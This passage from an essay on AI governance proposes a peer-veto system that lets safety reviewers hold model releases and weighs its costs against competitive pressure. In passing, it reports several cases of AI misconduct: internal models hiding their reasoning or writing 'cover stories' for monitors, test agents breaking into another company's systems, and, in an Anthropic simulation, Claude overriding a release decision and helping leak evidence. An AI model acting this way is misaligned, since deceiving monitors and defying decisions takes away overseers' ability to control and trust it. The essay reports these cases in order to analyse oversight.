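The eleventh reviewer can demand a new test on her own because she may notice things that the standard tests can't show. Suppose again that a fault in those tests hides 30% of dangers. If she flags the model and the other ten find nothing, there is a 16% chance that it is dangerous. If the only flag comes from one of the ten, the chance is less than 2%.

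A reviewer gets a hold by writing a short note on what might go wrong, what she saw, and what result would change her mind. "Something about its tone bothers me" is enough for a one-day hold. For a longer hold, she must name a test that the company hasn't run or a gap in its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case has to show that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer therefore only has to show that the evidence fails to support some step in the company's argument, not that the model is dangerous. A moral objection to a customer isn't grounds for a hold, but she can still decline to work on the release.

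The one-day hold applies only once to each version of a model, so reviewers can't extend the delay by taking turns. No hold can stop a rollback or an urgent security fix, because delaying those could make users less safe.

A panel of three can lift a longer hold early, or renew a 30-day hold once if there is new evidence. The objectors choose one member, the head of safety chooses another, and the third comes from an outside organisation that already assesses the company's models. As with the nurses' committees in Texas, nobody on the panel may manage the objectors. Panel members also may not earn a bonus from the launch. The hold ends after the second 30 days, which prevents the kind of "filibuster" that OpenAI's framework rules out.

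No one can override the one-day hold, which would expire before executives could settle a dispute over it. Only the chief executive can override any other hold, and must answer the objection point by point in writing. The board's safety committee receives that answer and the reviewers' objection in their own words at least two days before the launch, so directors have time to stop it. This makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision and prevents managers from softening the objection before it reaches the board.

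The company tells the outside assessors about every hold longer than a day. If the chief executive overrides an objection about catastrophic harm, the company also tells state regulators before launching the model. It doesn't have to publish the objection immediately, since a description of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. Once a year it publishes the number of holds and overrides, how long the holds lasted, and whether the problems reviewers feared turned out to be real. Outsiders could then make their first good estimate of how often reviewers raise false alarms.

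The company can't punish a reviewer who had a reasonable basis for objecting, even if she was wrong. Her bonus can't depend on the launch date. For a year after an objection, the company can't dismiss or demote her without the consent of the board's safety committee. Reviewers send their answers to a coordinator, and executives see the reasons and the number of objectors but not their names.

Anonymity seems to matter even when an employer is sympathetic. In July 2026 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have wanted to hide their names from strangers online rather than from their managers. With only eleven reviewers, executives will sometimes guess who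 objected, so the rules on pay and dismissal probably matter more than secrecy.

### The GPT-4o update under this design

An objection to the GPT-4o update would have had to come before the A/B test in April 2025. With eleven reviewers, the objector would have been one of the expert testers who found the model slightly off. The other ten would probably have had no concerns, because the automated tests looked good.

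Her objection would still have allowed five days for a new test. She might have written that the model agreed with her too readily, and a colleague could then have compared how the old and new versions responded to obviously bad ideas. If the new version had failed, OpenAI would have had up to 30 days to fix it. In the meantime, users would have kept the previous version, which OpenAI ended up restoring.

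But the testers were only uneasy about the model's tone, and perhaps none of them would have objected. The new test could also have missed the problem, especially if the worst flattery appeared only in long conversations with vulnerable people. If there was a 50% chance that a tester would object and a 70% chance that the new test would then find the fault, the design would have had about a one in three chance of stopping the update. Both figures are guesses, but the design could not have stopped the update unless a tester objected.

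### A model for internal use only

A launch-day veto would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built for long tasks. The company paused it after internal use revealed failures its tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

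The eleven reviewers would probably have let this model through at first, since the tests gave them little reason to object. So the design needs more checkpoints after internal use begins. The rules could require the company to consult the reviewers again before it gives a model internet access, lets it train other models, or opens it to many more staff. An employee who sees the model misbehave could also ask any reviewer to call a one-day hold.

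OpenAI paused this model without a peer veto. A veto would have made more difference when the company wanted to restore access, because the reviewers could have blocked that until they were satisfied with the new evaluations.

However, reviewers can't object to behaviour they never see. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A reviewer using a different method might catch this, but adding more reviewers who read the same misleading text wouldn't help.

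A veto over deployment also doesn't cover training and testing. It has to allow some testing, because nobody could otherwise find out whether a model was safe. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points to decisions that OpenAI's employees made during that episode, such as how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, and how quickly to resume. This design would have covered none of them. OpenAI's 30-minute alarm rule and its senior leaders' vetoes over training are better suited to such decisions, so a company would need those as well.

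### Would rivals simply overtake a cautious company?

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (full text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,200 employees had signed it by the day after its publication, and a week later *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, put the number above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

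In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that experts attribute this request to the risk that a company slowing down alone will lose ground to less cautious rivals. By this account, the developers want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them and let somebody check that a slowdown is really happening.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei already has the authority to delay Anthropic's models, so a lack of authority can hardly be why he signed. The problem for someone in his position is that using it could put the company behind its competitors. A peer veto would not reduce that risk to the company, but it would give the first decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on beating a competitor.

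Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all players would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In February 2026, Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly when it weakened its commitment to pause training. Axios reported that the company cited the possibility that one developer would pause while others carried on.

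OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is partial evidence against the argument that slowing down alone is always too costly. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause and had said only days earlier that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

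The pause was only partial, though (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to stop because its agents had just attacked another company. It paused again in September after disclosing more misbehaviour by its agents, and said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI has since proposed shared safety thresholds for all developers, arguing that a lab holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A company may therefore be able to slow down alone for a few weeks after a scandal, but perhaps not routinely.

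Most holds under this design would be much shorter than that. The open letter concerns the speed of a whole field over months or years, while a reviewer's objection delays one model by a day, or by five if the concern remains after a first review. OpenAI managed without GPT-6.1 Astra for over a month, so it could surely tolerate a five-day delay. The competitive argument is much stronger against a 30-day hold. Two of those in a year would delay a company by two months, which could be longer than its lead over its nearest rival.

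A chief executive could override a hold because a competitor was about to release a similar model, but he would have to give the directors that reason in writing and tell them that his reviewers thought the model dangerous. He might be right to release it, and if so, the directors should be able to see why.

### Abuse, neglect and obedient reviewers

A reviewer could use the veto to settle a grudge, or to fight a military contract while claiming to worry about safety. Under this design, one such reviewer could waste a day, which costs $2 million in the example. The eleventh reviewer could waste five more days, which would cost $10 million, but she would have to name a test that the company could run. Companies routinely lose more than that to ordinary bugs, but a reviewer who objected to every release would soon become intolerable. The panel could then recommend replacing her, and would have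 to give the board its reasons.

People are probably more likely to leave a veto unused than to abuse it. Many New Mexico nurses had never heard of their right to object, and a rig worker may never have seen anyone stop a job. OpenAI's dissent report suggests one remedy, which is to require somebody to write the best case against every release. Criticism then becomes routine work, and other reviewers can support a written case instead of starting a dispute themselves. But the report could also become a formality, with its author listing a few harmless faults each time. The company could occasionally plant a known fault in a model under test to check whether the reviewers find it and call a hold.

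Managers could also defeat the veto by choosing reviewers who never object. Executives already have a lot of control over who does safety work, and they can reorganise staff who might object without asking anyone. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

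Drawing reviewers by lot makes it harder for managers to pick a panel that agrees with them. Suppose 30 people are qualified and ten of them would flag a particular model. A manager who knows their views can appoint ten of the other twenty, and none of the reviewers will flag it. If the company draws ten names at random, there is about a 75% chance that at least three will be people who would flag the model, which is enough for a five-day hold. But managers still decide whom to hire, so over several years they could fill the whole pool with people who agree with them. The choice of the eleventh reviewer is even easier to manipulate, since few people may have the right skills and somebody has to pick one. The outside assessors could make that choice.

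### Who answers for the decision?

Executives could use a peer veto to avoid blame. If a model harms people after the reviewers did not veto it, the chief executive can say that the experts could have stopped it. The reviewers might then veto every model to protect themselves, or refuse to serve.

The rules should say that a reviewer's silence is not approval. A named executive should sign every release, whether or not reviewers object, and remain responsible for it. Reviewers should confirm only that they had enough time and access to do their work. This confirmation would also help outsiders notice when a company gives its reviewers too little time, such as two hours.

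Directors have the opposite complaint, that they could be responsible for a decision they didn't control. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. If a panel of testers blocked a release and the company lost a month's sales, shareholders could vote out or sue the directors but not the testers.

That is a good reason to let senior people override the reviewers, so this design lets the chief executive do so and gives the board the last word. As a result, the veto can't stop a determined chief executive with a compliant board. Research ethics boards at American universities have more power, because federal rules bar the university from overruling their rejections. A company that simply promised its engineers the same power could withdraw the promise.

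The design would still require chief executives to write down, before a launch, why the objectors were wrong. No chief executive had to do this in the known cases of overruled warnings. Some would find that they couldn't explain why, or would prefer a five-day test to a document that could later appear in court. Others would ask a lawyer to write something bland, and the requirement would then work only if the directors noticed.

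### Are engineers losing their leverage?

If companies come to depend less on their engineers, the engineers will have a greater need for a formal veto. The research institute Brookings argued that a few committed employees can influence AI development because building anything new takes many people, although perhaps none of them can stop a release alone. AI systems are now doing more of that work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and put the figure for September at over 90%. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision.

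An engineer who refuses to write a piece of code now causes her manager very little trouble, but she is probably harder to replace than these percentages suggest. The remaining engineers tell the models what to do and check the results, and a company might struggle to replace the one person who understands why a monitoring system keeps failing. An engineer's refusal to vouch for a model could matter more than her refusal to work on it, as long as somebody requires a human to vouch for it.

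Recent evidence on staff leverage is mixed. Google's staff got the company to leave Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 they failed to stop a new Pentagon deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," according to Fortune (2026). Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would have had little effect on the Pentagon. This limit on staff leverage is unrelated to automation, and staff could have lost even if Google's models had never written any code.

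The threat of resignations may still influence decisions at OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of the company's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman doesn't work at OpenAI, and other pressures could explain the pause just as well.

If engineers' leverage is shrinking, those who want a veto should ask for it soon, while companies still compete to hire them. They should also want it written in a document that executives can't change alone, because a rule in a staff handbook could disappear in the next reorganisation. OpenAI accepted stronger powers for its board's safety committee in an agreement with Delaware's attorney general. A similar agreement could protect a peer veto even after a company no longer needed most of the engineers who had asked for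 it.

### Should an AI system's objection count?

Anthropic has tested what an AI system might do when its employer ignores a warning. In a simulation described in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Claude kept acting on a safety concern about a model after a fictional version of Amodei had decided to release it, and helped an employee leak the evidence. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, asked who would be accountable for such actions.

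An AI system's objection should not count towards the three flags, because nobody can hold the system responsible for a false alarm, and copies of one model would share the same blind spots. The company that trained it could also train it to object less. But a model that has read every test log may well find a problem that eleven busy people missed, so a reviewer should be free to check its evidence and object in her own name.
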